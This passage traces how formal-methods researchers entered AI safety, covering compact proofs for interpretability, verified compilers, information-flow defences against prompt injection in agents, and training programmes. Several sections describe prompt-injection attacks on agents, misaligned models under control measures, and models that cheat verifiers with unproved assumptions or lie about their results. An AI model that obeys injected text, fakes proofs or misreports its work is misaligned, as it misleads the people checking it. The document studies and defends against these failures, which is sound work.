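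Filan suggested checking a random sample of the entries and accepting a guarantee that holds with high probability. Gross thought this was a great idea and had been looking for someone to work on it. The first reason he gave for starting with proofs was that he understood them better, though he gave others, such as their long mathematical history. People recruited for a particular skill will often start with the methods they know, and a statistician might have started with samples.

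### What the proof engineer added

Interpretability researchers already had a demanding test of explanations called causal scrubbing. They replace the activity that is irrelevant according to an explanation with activity from other inputs, then check whether the network still behaves the same way. Before he joined Gross's project, Lawrence Chan co-wrote the paper that introduced causal scrubbing.

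Gross respects the test but thinks it can be fooled. The best possible explanation by its standard is the entire network, which explains nothing. Counting the parts of an explanation doesn't fix this, because someone could call the entire network a single part. A short summary isn't enough either. If a network always finds the largest number, "it finds the largest number" is brief and accurate but leaves out how the network does it. A compact proof has to connect the network's particular weights to the answer, and keeping the proof short requires knowing how those weights produce the answer.

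His experience with slow proofs also affected how he searched for proofs. He would set a limit on computation, for example that it should grow no faster than the cube of the vocabulary size, and then ask how much of each part of the network he could check within that limit.

He did not do this alone. Agrawal helped develop the idea of assuming the worst about unexplained parts, and two junior colleagues, Thomas Kwa and Euan Ong, contributed substantially to the cubic proof. Chan turned informal claims into formal theorem statements. Nobody used a proof assistant. As with Geoffrey Irving's work on debate, the useful part of the training was knowing what a complete argument requires, and very little of that was specific to proof assistants.

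### Clocks and groups

The next task was modular addition, which works like arithmetic on a twelve-hour clock, where nine plus five is two. Earlier researchers had found that small networks do this by placing numbers around a circle, but had not explained how the neurons in the middle produce the answer. Chun Hei Yip, Agrawal and Gross found in 2024 that the neurons together carry out numerical integration, according to the summary in Gross's *Papers and Presentations*. This method estimates the area under a curve by adding up the areas of thin boxes, and each neuron supplies one box.

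This explanation greatly reduces the computation the proof requires. Brute force takes roughly as many steps as the number of weights multiplied by the number of inputs, whereas this part of the proof takes roughly the number of weights plus the number of inputs. With 10,000 of each, that is 20,000 steps instead of 100 million. However, the guarantee is poor. Gross told Filan that he knows which boxes the network uses, but not why the overestimates and underestimates cancel so well. He also said that whenever he got stuck shortening a proof, he turned out to have misunderstood something about the network. That supports the idea that proof length measures understanding, though the evidence comes from the person who proposed the idea.

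Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi, Jacob Drori and Gross then studied networks that learn group operations, a family of tasks that includes modular addition and combining rotations. Their proof takes 30% as long as brute force and guarantees at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. That isn't good enough for practical verification, but proofs they built from two earlier explanations of the same networks gave no useful guarantee at all. This is the best evidence that compact proofs can be used to distinguish a fuller explanation from a less complete one.

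Filan, who managed Wu's research on that project, remembered much of it as tedious work on error terms. Gross replied that the tedious part carried over to other tasks. The methods he devised for bounding errors in the largest-number task worked unchanged for modular addition and for groups, and he expects them to work for almost any network that multiplies matrices.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) judges interpretability methods by the virtues a good explanation should have. According to the paper, compact proofs directly optimise for two of these virtues, accuracy and simplicity. It also cites a 2025 paper by Jaburi and others.

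### The objection that it does not scale

All three tasks used one-layer networks. By Gross's rough estimate, the language model DeepSeek-V3 has 600–700 billion weights, around 80 million times as many as the networks that find the largest number. Its inputs are also far longer and more varied.

Filan asked whether anyone would ever have a compact proof about a model of that kind. Gross thinks no one will for models as companies deploy them, unless the proof is essentially brute force with a few near-identical inputs merged, such as the same word with and without a capital letter. Where the stakes are extremely high, he thinks a developer could retrain a model to fit whatever partial explanation exists and then prove things about the retrained model. He sees no fundamental obstacle to this but expects it to be very difficult.

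In early 2025 he was trying the method on a small language model. His team used a crosscoder, a second network that describes the activity in all the model's layers as a mixture of "features", only a few of which are active at once. The proof would assume that this description is right, then bound its errors feature by feature instead of input by input. This works only if the features don't affect one another much, so the proof would also have to check every pair of features.

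Four weeks into the project, Gross already expected its guarantees to be worthless. He hadn't yet worked out whether the proof would take less computation than brute force even in theory, and conceded it would be "slightly embarrassing" if it didn't. He wanted the project to produce a list of the features that interact, because that would show other researchers where their explanations were incomplete.

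This is also his general answer to the objection. Even a proof that nobody can finish may show researchers what they don't understand. The attempts so far suggest that researchers should study the non-linear steps and try to explain a whole network on all its data instead of picking out small pieces. If AI systems start explaining other AI systems, researchers will also need a way to score the explanations that a clever system cannot game. Proofs could help because anyone can check and measure them, whereas a labelled list of neurons is hard to grade.

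The answer is only partly satisfying. On a large model, every explanation available today would produce a guarantee close to zero, so the guarantees could not be used to rank the explanations. The list of interacting features might rank them, but it is no longer backed by a complete proof, which was the reason to trust the method.

Filan also objected that average accuracy is a poor measure of a system that almost always behaves well but very occasionally does something disastrous. Gross replied that the proofs already divide inputs into cases, so a researcher can give the dangerous ones as much weight as they like, although the guarantee may become much worse. He also thinks that proving even a weak safety property can establish a lot. For example, a proof that a web browser never prints a document unless the user clicks "print" would also show that attackers cannot run their own code on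 it, since such code could print.

For an AI system, the property might be that a second, not very trustworthy model never flags the system's output as unsafe. Filan said that a compact proof of this must be very hard to get if it would achieve so much, and that he was becoming more pessimistic. Gross thought the pessimism was warranted.

### From explaining networks to verifying their code

By the time of that interview, Gross was already planning to do something else. Asked about guaranteed safe AI, he said it makes much more sense to prove things about what AI systems produce than about the systems themselves. In a critical setting, he would have a general language model write a smaller, ordinary program for the job and verify that program, rather than install the model and try to verify it.

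Gross thought that frontier models could nearly write the necessary proofs, which are long but seldom deep. The benchmark results that Nora Ammann later cited for ARIA's change of course suggest that he was broadly right. He saw the remaining difficulties as mostly engineering. A proof is often 10 to 100 times as long as the code it covers, so verifying Linux's 30 million lines might take 300 million to 3 billion lines of proof. A proof with a small mistake proves nothing, whereas code with a small mistake is usually still useful. Proof assistants also become very slow on large programs, and Gross estimated that at most two performance engineers have ever worked on Coq in its roughly 40 years. He had written his thesis on this problem, so few people were better placed to work on it.

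Gross and Agrawal founded Theorem in San Francisco in 2025. Y Combinator's *Jobs at Theorem* lists a team of four. VentureBeat's *Theorem wants to stop AI-written bugs before they ship* reports that the company raised $6 million, and that Gross says it differs from rivals by focusing only on overseeing software at scale, rather than on mathematics. Its tools are for engineers who need to know that a change to a critical system is correct before they accept it.

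Whether AI safety retained Gross depends on how the field is defined. He had been in contact with it for ten years by then, longer than most recruits in this history, and Theorem aims to keep up with the volume of code that AI systems write, a goal ARIA now shares. MATS's profile *Jason Gross* lists Theorem as his employer and still describes him as leading a team that formalises explanations of neural networks. But such profiles are often out of date, and Theorem's customers have no obvious reason to pay for that research.

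Gross's daily work probably looks much more like Fiat Cryptography than like the study of 151 small transformers. Unlike Kumar, who stopped working on proofs when he moved to alignment, Gross returned to them, and he might have founded a similar company if he had never met anyone from MIRI. Agrawal changed direction more clearly. Her MATS profile mentions no formal methods before the ARC project, and she now runs a verification company with a collaborator from that project.

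## Programming-language security applied to AI agents

Jason Gross went to MIRI and took up its questions, while his doctoral adviser, Adam Chlipala, argued that a problem from his own field would teach people something about AI safety. In the 2026 post *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers*, Chlipala proposes building a compiler that keeps improving itself, with a proof that no version goes wrong. Other programming-language and security researchers have also applied what they know to AI agents, which are language models that can act by calling tools such as an email program or a bank account.

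### A compiler that compiles itself

A compiler translates programs, usually from a language that people write into the machine code that a processor runs. It suits verification because "correct" is easy to define: the translation must do the same thing as the original. Write P ≡ Q if programs P and Q give the same output for every input. A compiler C is correct if, for every program P,

C(P) ≡ P

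A compiler is a program, so it can compile its own source code. If the original compiler is C₀, the result is C₁ = C₀(C₀). By the theorem, C₁ ≡ C₀, so C₁ produces the same correct translations as C₀, though it may be faster or need less memory. The same argument applies to C₂ and, by induction, to every later generation, so only C₀ needs a difficult proof.

Löb's theorem stopped MIRI's self-modifying agents from proving their successors trustworthy. It isn't an obstacle for a compiler that compiles itself, because a person proves one theorem about all the programs it compiles, including the compiler itself. But this works only because every generation has to meet the same specification as the first. An AI system that redesigns itself is meant to gain new abilities, and the proof doesn't cover those.

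Few verified compilers can compile themselves. CompCert, the best known, compiles C but is written in the language of the proof assistant Rocq, so it cannot compile its own source code. Chlipala's Fiat Cryptography includes a compiler for part of Rocq's language, but that part is too limited to write the compiler in. CakeML, which Ramana Kumar worked on before he moved to alignment, can compile itself.

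Chlipala wants a verified compiler that also searches through huge numbers of possible programs and uses many processors at once, as AI developers do. Existing ones do little of either. He expects the work to be worth paying for, since better compilers reduce the hardware that AI needs. He also sees a precedent for AI risk in a 1984 lecture by Ken Thompson, who explained how a compiler could pass a hidden flaw to later versions of itself without leaving a trace in the source code. Researchers could study security flaws of this kind in place of a rogue superintelligence, which nobody can yet experiment on.

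### How a correct program can leak a secret

Chlipala's main warning is that a program can meet its specification and still reveal secrets. He gives the example of an employee who asks a company's email server for his messages. The server also holds his boss's mail, which he must not learn about.

The property he needs is noninterference, which means that secret inputs make no difference to what an unauthorised observer can see. Let *e* be the employee's inbox, *b* the boss's inbox, and view(*e*, *b*) everything the employee observes. Noninterference requires that, for all *e*, *b*₁ and *b*₂,

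view(*e*, *b*₁) = view(*e*, *b*₂)

Suppose the specification requires only that the server return each of the employee's messages once, in any order. Engineers like this freedom because the server can then list messages in the order they are stored. But if the employee has two messages, A and B, the server could list A first when the boss's inbox is empty and B first when it is not. Both orders meet the specification, yet the order reveals whether the boss's inbox is empty. With ten messages, the order can carry almost 22 bits of information.

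Requiring "newest first", with a fixed rule for ties, solves this problem. The list then depends only on *e*, so changing *b* cannot affect it.

The employee may see more than the list, however. If the server answers more slowly when the boss has a lot of mail, the delay also reveals information, so the specification has to include running time in what the employee sees. Even that may not be enough if a stranger's program shares the same hardware and can detect when the server writes to memory. A proof of noninterference covers only the observations that somebody thought to include, much as a proof about an AI system depends on its world model.

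### Choosing once from a safe menu

The advice to give one fixed answer is hard to apply to a compiler, because a program has many correct translations and people want the compiler to look for better ones. But if several customers share a compiler, one customer's confidential code could influence the choices it makes for another.

Chlipala's remedy is to define a menu of deterministic behaviours, each of them safe, and let the system choose one. For the email server, the menu might contain "newest first", "oldest first" and "by sender". The difference from the loose specification is in what the server may choose, and when:

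- **Loose specification:** for every *e* and *b*, the server may choose any order.
- **Menu:** the server chooses one rule *f*, and for every *e* and *b* it lists the messages in the order *f*(*e*).

In the menu example, the same rule must apply whatever the boss's inbox contains, so the order cannot reveal anything about the inbox. In Chlipala's words, the system "gets to surprise us exactly once". His group has used this idea to prove that compilers introduce no timing leaks, by letting only non-secret information influence the choice. It has used a similar approach for hardware that prevents secrets from leaking between servers.

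The hard part for AI safety is writing the menu. Chlipala imagines one whose options all respect human rights but differ in how future factories are designed, and says that people may "somehow know" that each option is safe. He doesn't explain how they would know, which is the same difficulty as defining "harmless". He describes the idea as the closest thing he has so far to a reusable principle for alignment.

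Safety researchers do not appear to have replied publicly, although Chlipala also posted the proposal on LessWrong, a forum where many of them write. The one comment under the original post points to a smaller problem about verified compilers, published by Basis, that seemed beyond current AI models.

### Labels on everything an agent reads

Like an email server, an agent can leak secrets, but what it reads can also change what it does. Prompt injection is text in an email or web page that an agent treats as an instruction from its user. Developers often train models to ignore such text or use filters to remove it, but neither method is guaranteed to work. Information-flow control instead limits what an agent may do based on where its data came from.

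*SPA* (2026) traces this approach to two older ideas in computer security. A confidentiality label records who may read a piece of data, and an integrity label records how much to trust it. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft team describes FIDES, an agent system that attaches both labels to everything it handles.

When a system combines data, it also combines their labels. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. A summary of one trusted and one untrusted document is untrusted. Nobody can reliably tell which parts of the input a language model used, so FIDES gives the model's output the combined label of everything the model has read.

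Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels against a policy. Costa and colleagues give two basic rules:

- An action with consequences, such as a payment, may go ahead only if it comes from a trusted context.
- A tool may send information only to people who are allowed to read it.

The first rule would stop an ordinary agent from paying any bill after it had read a stranger's email. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted text in a variable and showing the main model only the variable's name. A second model, which has no tools, can read the text and answer questions about it.

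Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting.

1. The agent fetches the emails, and FIDES hides their contents in a variable.
2. The second model answers one question about them, yes or no: is there a meeting request?
3. The main model looks at the answer. If it is "yes", it asks the second model to put the details into a fixed format, which FIDES stores in another variable.
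4. The main model passes that variable to the calendar tool without reading it.

FIDES can include an answer's type in its label, so a policy can accept a yes-or-no answer derived from untrusted text, such as emails, but reject free text. With a yes-or-no answer, the emails influence the main model's plan by a single bit.

Edoardo Debenedetti, Ilia Shumailov and others at Google DeepMind and elsewhere introduced CaMeL in 2025. It is stricter about planning than FIDES, which lets the main model decide what to do next as it goes along. In CaMeL, one model receives only the user's request and trusted descriptions of the tools, and writes the whole plan as a Python program (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*). A second model processes untrusted data. An interpreter runs the program, tracks which values depend on which others, and checks each tool call against the policy.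 The untrusted data can determine which branch of the plan runs but can never add a step.

### How strong the guarantees are

FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, a weaker property than noninterference. Under explicit secrecy, no sequence of steps the agent might follow, treated as a fixed program, may copy secret data to anywhere an observer can see. The property does not restrict what the observer could work out from the agent's choice of sequence.

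The leaky email server would pass this test because neither sequence, whether it lists A or B first, copies anything from the boss's inbox. Costa and colleagues accept this weakness because full noninterference would effectively forbid an agent from doing anything publicly visible after using a tool that may read a secret. Their result also treats the language model as deterministic and leaves out timing.

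CaMeL has no comparable theorem. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found gaps in its tracking when a program chooses between branches and when data pass through code outside the interpreter. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) had already criticised CaMeL's use of Python, which makes plans hard to analyse before they run, and recommended a small language designed for security.

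Garby and colleagues built LLMbda, a language for agents, and proved in Lean that every program in it satisfies a form of noninterference, including programs that a model writes while the agent is running. A language model's answers are partly random, so their definition compares the probabilities of what an observer sees. It also allows secrets to affect whether a program finishes, but they prove that this leak is limited. When two runs differ only in their secrets, the distributions of what an observer sees differ by at most the runs' average probability of not finishing. If each run has a 2% chance of never finishing, the probability of any particular observation differs by at most two percentage points.

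The researchers proved properties of the same program that runs the agent and calls the model, which, as far as they know, nobody had done before. A type theorist or proof engineer could start on this kind of work without first learning to train neural networks.

### The cost in completed tasks

AgentDojo, a benchmark for defences against prompt injection, includes 97 simulated user tasks involving email, travel, banking and Slack. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on these tasks with GPT-4o. The table shows how many tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

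| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policy | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policy | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Without a policy, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent. By the team's own count, no attack succeeded against either agent under a policy. But the average completion rate across the four settings falls from 84% for the unprotected agent to 50% for FIDES, which is hard to reconcile with the "modest loss" that the paper describes. FIDES did better with o1, a reasoning model, which raised its score on travel tasks from 41% to 68%. Some failures are unavoidable under the policy, since many banking tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file that the policy treats as untrusted.

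The count of zero also depends on how the team set up and scored the test. AgentDojo scored three attacks on FIDES as successful, but the team dismissed them after checking by hand. Across the experiment, some of the dismissed results involved actions that the policy allowed. The team also labelled data as untrusted wherever the benchmark contained an attack, but a real company wouldn't know in advance where the attacks are.

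Garby and colleagues ran their own tests of CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with GPT-5.2. CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs with its policy off and 18 with it on. Their own agent, written in LLMbda, completed 36 and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacked runs across three models. However, it enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, and its planning model may declare in advance that certain untrusted data are acceptable. Garby and colleagues were also testing a competing system, on only 16 distinct tasks, with margins of error of around 20 percentage points. The results are therefore clearer evidence that enforcement reduces task completion than that either system is better.

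Types offer another way to make security less burdensome. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026), an agent must write its actions as a Haskell program, and a type checker rejects unsafe programs before they run. Suppose an agent is compiling a bibliography and may add only entries from a certain database. The programmer defines a type called Trusted that only a database lookup can produce, and the function that writes to the bibliography accepts only Trusted values. The agent can sort and filter entries, but it cannot add made-up references. For information flow, Zhou and colleagues reuse LIO, a Haskell library that checks labels as a program runs.

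On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, their system completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL when both enforced policies. Every recent model they tried resisted all 105 attacks even without a policy, so the benchmark's attacks can no longer be used to tell whether a defence works. They therefore simulated a worst case in which part of the agent obeys the attacker completely. Without policies, up to 42% of these attacks succeeded. With policies, the system resisted all 735 attacks for each of four models but completed 33% to 44% fewer tasks.

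Some later systems try to finish tasks that would otherwise be blocked. *APPA* (2026) describes a system that looks for a permitted way to continue when an action breaks the policy. The system completed between 64.2% and 91% of its tasks and let no attack through in 1,320 protected runs. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) lists such recovery as a separate branch of information-flow research.

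Peters-Gill and his co-authors address a different weakness. When one CaMeL agent passes text to another, the second treats it as a trusted request from its user, even if part of it came from an untrusted source. Verification researchers know this kind of problem, because proofs about the parts of a system often don't combine into a proof about the whole. Peters-Gill's group proposes a protocol, multi-CaMeL, that sends instructions and data through separate channels and keeps the labels attached. In their tests, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used it separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. Agents complete fewer tasks with the protocol, but the loss is smaller with more capable models.

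### Harm that the policy allows

All these defences enforce a policy that somebody has to write. If the policy lets an agent email a colleague, the agent may send that colleague a false or cruel message. A stranger's email can still distort a summary, even though it cannot change who receives the summary. *SPA* points out that when each tool has its own detailed policy, the guarantee depends on every policy being correct and complete.

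The more serious gap for AI safety is that Costa and colleagues assume the user and the language model are trustworthy. A harmful request from the user carries a trusted label, and so does a harmful plan that the main model makes by itself, if it has read nothing untrusted. The rule about payments would not stop either.

Other parts of these systems do not depend on the model's intentions. The rule about who may receive information applies regardless of why the model sends it. Garby and colleagues' theorem holds for any code the model writes, and a type checker rejects a forbidden program whether its writer was deceived, mistaken or malicious. These limits are useful for AI control because they can keep a misaligned model away from certain files and recipients, but they cannot make it use its remaining permissions well.

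### Who built the defences

CaMeL came largely from machine-learning security researchers. Two of them, Debenedetti and Florian Tramèr, had also helped create AgentDojo. Six of the FIDES paper's nine authors had worked together on a 2024 paper about tracking information through language models. The FIDES paper takes the concepts of noninterference and explicit secrecy from earlier computer security research.

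The later systems draw more clearly on programming-languages research. Nadia Polikarpova co-wrote a 2020 paper on enforcing information-flow policies with types, and now applies the same kind of tool to agents. David Sands helped develop the mathematical framework that he and his colleagues later used to define noninterference for LLMbda.

There is little sign that the provable safety agenda drew any of these researchers to this work. Costa and colleagues cite no work on guaranteed safe AI, though they do cite a paper on formal guarantees for agents from a 2024 workshop on AI safety. They explain their interest by citing the needs of businesses, banks and hospitals. The US National Science Foundation and a Microsoft fellowship supported Polikarpova's project. Reference lists and acknowledgements are weak evidence of motive, but here they all suggest that ordinary security problems were enough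 to attract these researchers. The clearest link to the AI safety community is multi-CaMeL, which has an author who works at the mentoring programme MATS.

Demand for the product also seems to come from outside AI safety, since developers can want protection from prompt injection without having an opinion about superintelligence. Microsoft has released FIDES as part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, and presents it as a defence against prompt injection. According to Microsoft's documentation, it provides labels for trusted and untrusted content, and for public, private and user-specific information.

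Like Gross, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham went from proving things about neural networks to securing what AI systems do. According to MATS's *Krishnamurthy Dvijotham (Dj)*, he co-founded the robust and verified AI team at DeepMind, then founded an AI security research team at the software company ServiceNow, and now leads work on secure agents at Google DeepMind. Verifying a neural network typically means proving that small changes to its input cannot change its answer. The profile gives no reason for the change, so it doesn't show whether safety or commercial concerns mattered more.

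He is still interested in proofs. The projects he offers to MATS fellows include larger-scale provable defences for neural networks and a "science of specification" for agents. The latter would involve adapting methods from robotics and computer systems and finding out what people cannot specify formally. But he mainly asks applicants for programming experience, some familiarity with AI systems and mathematical maturity. Experience with formal methods is welcome but optional.

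## Fellowships, conferences and hackathons for newcomers

Krishnamurthy Dvijotham's MATS projects treat formal methods as a welcome extra. Since 2024, a small group of organisers has created routes into AI safety that focus mainly on formal methods. Max von Hippel, a formal methods researcher who helped set up several of them, explained why in *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program*. He thought that mechanistic interpretability had benefited greatly from MATS and online forums such as LessWrong, and that people who want to check AI systems' work with proofs needed the same kind of support.

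### A newsletter and a conference

In 2021, Quinn Dougherty doubted whether altruists should go into verification. In 2024, he started a newsletter for the area and organised a workshop called Proof Scaling at Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley.

He has since renamed the newsletter twice, each time with a more modest aim. The mid-2025 issue was titled *May June 2025 progress in guaranteed safe AI* (2025). By the end of that year the title was *Can we secure AI with formal methods November December 2025* (2025), and the next spring it was *Apr May 2026 AI security via formal methods* (2026). Guaranteed safe AI requires proofs about what an AI system does in the world. AI security mostly means protecting software and computers, including those that hold AI models, from attackers and misbehaving agents. The newsletter therefore introduced verification researchers in 2026 to a different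 project than it had a year earlier, probably one closer to their training.

In *Can we secure AI with formal methods January March 2026* (2026), Dougherty notes that some of his readers found him through a directory of AI safety organisations, while many others came from formal methods and sometimes wonder "who are all you AI existential safety wackos". He also gave up trying to cover all of secure program synthesis because people were writing too much about it. Von Hippel defines secure program synthesis as using a computer to generate a program, a specification of what "secure" means for that program, and a proof that the program meets the specification. Dougherty wanted to know whether anyone would use advances in this field to secure AI, and told his readers to assume that by default nobody would.

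The main meeting place is FMxAI, a conference that Atlas Computing hosts at SRI, a research institute in California. It had taken place at least twice by early 2026. It covers formal methods and AI in general, so it also attracts mathematicians who use AI to find proofs and may have no interest in safety. Evan Miyazono of Atlas trained as an applied physicist. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Evan Miyazono*, he earlier directed work on the Open Agency Architecture, a forerunner of Safeguarded AI, and Atlas now has support to build an AI tool that writes and checks specifications.

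ILLC's *P-AI-FM @ AAAI-26* announced a January 2026 workshop in Singapore that was also meant to bring the two communities together. Established researchers can easily attend such events because they don't have to leave their jobs. For the same reason, attendance is weak evidence that anyone has changed what they work on.

### The hackathon of May 2026

Apart Research, which runs short AI safety research events, held a hackathon with Atlas on secure program synthesis from 22 to 24 May 2026. *The Secure Program Synthesis Hackathon* (2026), from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, invited students and engineers who were curious about the subject as well as people already working on it. Applicants to the Montréal site had to write only a sentence or two about what they wanted to do.

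Teams could choose among four tracks:

- extracting specifications from documents, old code and other unclear sources;
- checking that a specification captures what people intended;
- generating several programs from one specification and comparing them;
- attacking proof assistants and other verification tools.

Most of this is about specifications, and none of it requires newcomers to be good at finding proofs by hand.

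Apart Research lists nine hackathon projects dated 25 May but does not seem to have published how many people took part. Another Apart hackathon that January, on manipulation by AI, drew more than 500 participants and 70 projects.

One team built Chorus, which works out what a function requires from how other programs use it. They tested it on Python's `groupby` function, which groups neighbouring items with the same label. If the list isn't sorted by label, the same label can end up in several groups. The function's built-in description doesn't mention this, but Chorus worked out from 30 uses of the function that the list should be sorted first. A second team tried to guess specifications for C functions by running them on many inputs, but reported that there were too many possibilities to search.

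A third team tested whether a second language model could help the first one repair code that fails verification. They used 50 tasks in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. With the helper, the share solved within two attempts rose from 66% to 72%, or three more tasks, but the final success rate stayed the same. Of the 42 tasks solved both with and without the helper, nine took fewer attempts with it and six took more. If the helper had no effect, nine or more of those 15 tasks would still favor it about 30% of the time, so the difference could easily be chance. With a stronger helper, the system solved one task that every earlier setup had failed, after the helper pointed out a missing lemma.

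The project closest to a real safety problem was about access to dangerous biological information. A language model translates rules about clearance, training and expired approvals into a formal policy, and may silently drop a rule. The team planted faults in policies and compared ways to find them. Small sets of hand-written tests caught 63.3% of the faults, while the team's combination of checks, which included a solver that searches for counterexamples, caught 98.9%. But the team had simulated most of the policies and chosen the faults themselves, so the method may do worse on mistakes they didn't think to plant.

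It also needs a correct list of the rules to check against. When a commenter on *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program* objected that better specification tools would only move this problem elsewhere, von Hippel agreed and offered to introduce the commenter to well-funded people working on it.

### Catching a model in a false report

"Hollow Proofs", another of the nine projects, uses a verifier to measure whether language models are honest. Testing honesty requires knowing both what is true and what the model believes, since a wrong answer may be an honest mistake. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests for statements that a model makes under pressure but does not believe. The benchmark relies on asking the model what it believes, and there is no independent way to check the answer.

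The hackathon team gave models 121 tasks in Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. A programmer states what the code must do, and Verus checks a proof that it does. Verus's `assume` command makes it accept a statement without proof. Engineers use this as a temporary placeholder, but a model can use it to cheat. If the model assumes something false, it can prove anything, and Verus will accept even a sorting function that always returns an empty list. Verus's "no-cheating" mode rejects such proofs.

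The team could therefore sort a model's reports into cases like these:

| Verus's result | The model's report | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in both modes | Claims success | Honest |
| Passes only with an unproved assumption | Denies using one | Hollow proof |
| Fails, and the model judges that it failed | Claims success under pressure | Grounded lie |
| Fails, but the model thinks it passed | Claims success | Mistake |

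The wording of the question matters for telling a lie from a mistake. If the team asks "is your proof complete?", an overconfident model may honestly but wrongly say yes. So they ask "did your last check pass?", because the model has already seen the result. The team argues that a wrong answer can then only be a lie, which is slightly too strong because a model may lose track of a long output. They partly allow for this by also checking the model's stated belief against Verus, and they give no verdict if the belief is too unreliable.

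They tried this on two versions of DeepSeek-V4, an open-weight model. Both reported their results honestly under deadline pressure, even though both had shown they could cheat. This is mildly reassuring about the two models, but because neither lied, the pilot could not show that the method detects lying. It could also miss a model that rarely lies, since one that lies on 2% of tasks would have about a 9% chance of completing 121 tasks without lying.

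The method also assumes that Verus itself is correct. Von Hippel and Dougherty had warned in *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* that a formal proof can be slop too. Von Hippel later reported using an AI model trained for cybersecurity to look for soundness bugs, which let a tool accept a false proof. He says he confirmed such bugs in four of the five tools he tried, including Verus and Rocq. A model that found such a bug could produce a false proof that the no-cheating mode would miss.

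Still, "Hollow Proofs" is a good example of skill transfer. The team knew that verifiers have escape hatches and used this to set up a situation in which the truth is unusually easy to establish, rather than trying to prove that an AI system is honest. A machine-learning researcher without that background would have been less likely to think of it.

### The Secure Program Synthesis Fellowship

Von Hippel wrote in early 2026 that somebody should start a fellowship for this kind of research and that he was not working on one, but by the end of April he had helped to create one. Apart and Atlas gave mentors a week to apply, and Dougherty published an emergency edition of his newsletter, *Apply to Mentor Secure Program Synthesis Fellowship by May 5th* (2026), to persuade readers to do so. Projects were to begin on 15 June and finish by September, with a demonstration day in September or October.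 The organisers also invited the best hackathon teams to apply.

The fellowship has the same four subjects as the hackathon. Dougherty, who helped rate the mentors' proposals, told them "very informally and unofficially" that he would favour projects that directly protect AI systems. This preference makes sense because a fellow could do excellent work on any of the four subjects without touching AI safety.

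*Applications open for the Secure Program Synthesis Fellowship* describes part-time research in small teams. Fellows needed no particular background, had to commit at least eight hours a week, and were unpaid unless they needed a stipend. A fellow who worked the minimum from mid-June to mid-September would have put in about 100 hours. That is enough time for an engineer with a job to try the field, but far too little for a newcomer to become a verification expert.

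The fellowship's most useful recruits may be its mentors, who are already experts. It had 14 mentors or project streams. The mentors included Erik Meijer, a well-known designer of programming languages, Mike Dodds, who works on recovering specifications from existing software, and Shriram Krishnamurthi, who studies programming languages at Brown University. A mentor proposes a project, and Apart provides a team, a project manager and computing resources. A professor can therefore spend a summer directing work on AI security without giving up a post or retraining. The organisers also told mentors that they could use the four months to try out potential hires.

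Apart and Atlas do not appear to have published how many people applied, how many became fellows, or what their backgrounds were. As of early October 2026, there was no public list of finished projects or of where fellows went next. Some results may follow, since the organisers had planned the demonstration day for about then.

In *How Apart Research would use marginal funding to scale AI*, Apart describes two people from its earlier programmes. One was a digital forensics specialist who founded an AI security company after a fellowship, and the other was a hackathon participant who joined METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. Apart chose these successes for an appeal to donors. They show that its programmes can lead to jobs, but not how often, and neither is an example of someone coming from formal methods.

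Quinn Dougherty is looking for someone with formal methods skills to help protect AI data centres against the most capable attackers. He is also uneasy about some of the people who ask him for career advice. A career adviser he knows heard one person say outright that they wanted an AI job for the money and status, and that safety was the easiest way in. This happened once in hundreds of calls, but Dougherty is considering being choosier about whom he helps. The motives of a newcomer with no track record are harder to judge than those of a verification professor who moves into AI safety, because the professor usually has an easier way to make money.

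### Teaching AI to experts and proofs to engineers

Later in 2026, several philanthropic organisations asked von Hippel how to spend money on formal methods before AI makes serious cyberattacks cheap. He thinks a teenager with a few hundred dollars may soon be able to carry out attacks that required a state in 2018. He claims that formal methods could reduce this danger, not that they can solve AI safety in general. Three of his proposals are training programmes.

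| Proposal | Who would attend | What they would learn |
|---|---|---|
| "FM MATS", an international fellowship | Computer scientists from many countries | Protecting critical infrastructure with AI-assisted formal methods |
| Summer school | Doctoral students, professors and industry researchers in formal methods | AI safety, what current AI can do, and how to build agents |
| Online bootcamp, two to three months | Software engineers | AI-assisted verification tools, and how to recognise a worthless proof |

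Of these programs, only the summer school is designed to recruit existing experts. Its students would already know how to state and prove properties of programs, and would lack only an understanding of AI. Jan Leike needed years to move into machine learning, but von Hippel wants to teach only enough for a verification researcher to use AI agents and see where proofs might help secure them.

The bootcamp would create new users of formal methods. It is plausible only because AI can now write many of the proofs, and it would have to teach engineers to judge proofs they could not have written. In *VeriBench* (2026), the coding agents Codex and Claude Code produced files that all passed the type checker, but their theorems scored at most 0.105 for matching the meaning of the reference theorems. A language model assigned these scores, so they are estimates, but if they are roughly right, an engineer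 who trusts every proof that passes will often have proved the wrong thing.

The proposed fellowship is for "computer scientists", which could include both experts and beginners. Von Hippel wants it to have sites on several continents, in cities such as Cape Town and Hong Kong, and wants fellows to take their skills home. He rejects the quicker option of hiring students from Oxford and MIT, because banks and hospitals in Morocco, India and Mexico will need protection too. He also rejects paying a few people in San Francisco to have AI rewrite popular software in verified form. Much of what such software is supposed to do is recorded only in old emails and discussion threads, so the AI would lack a full specification to prove the software against.

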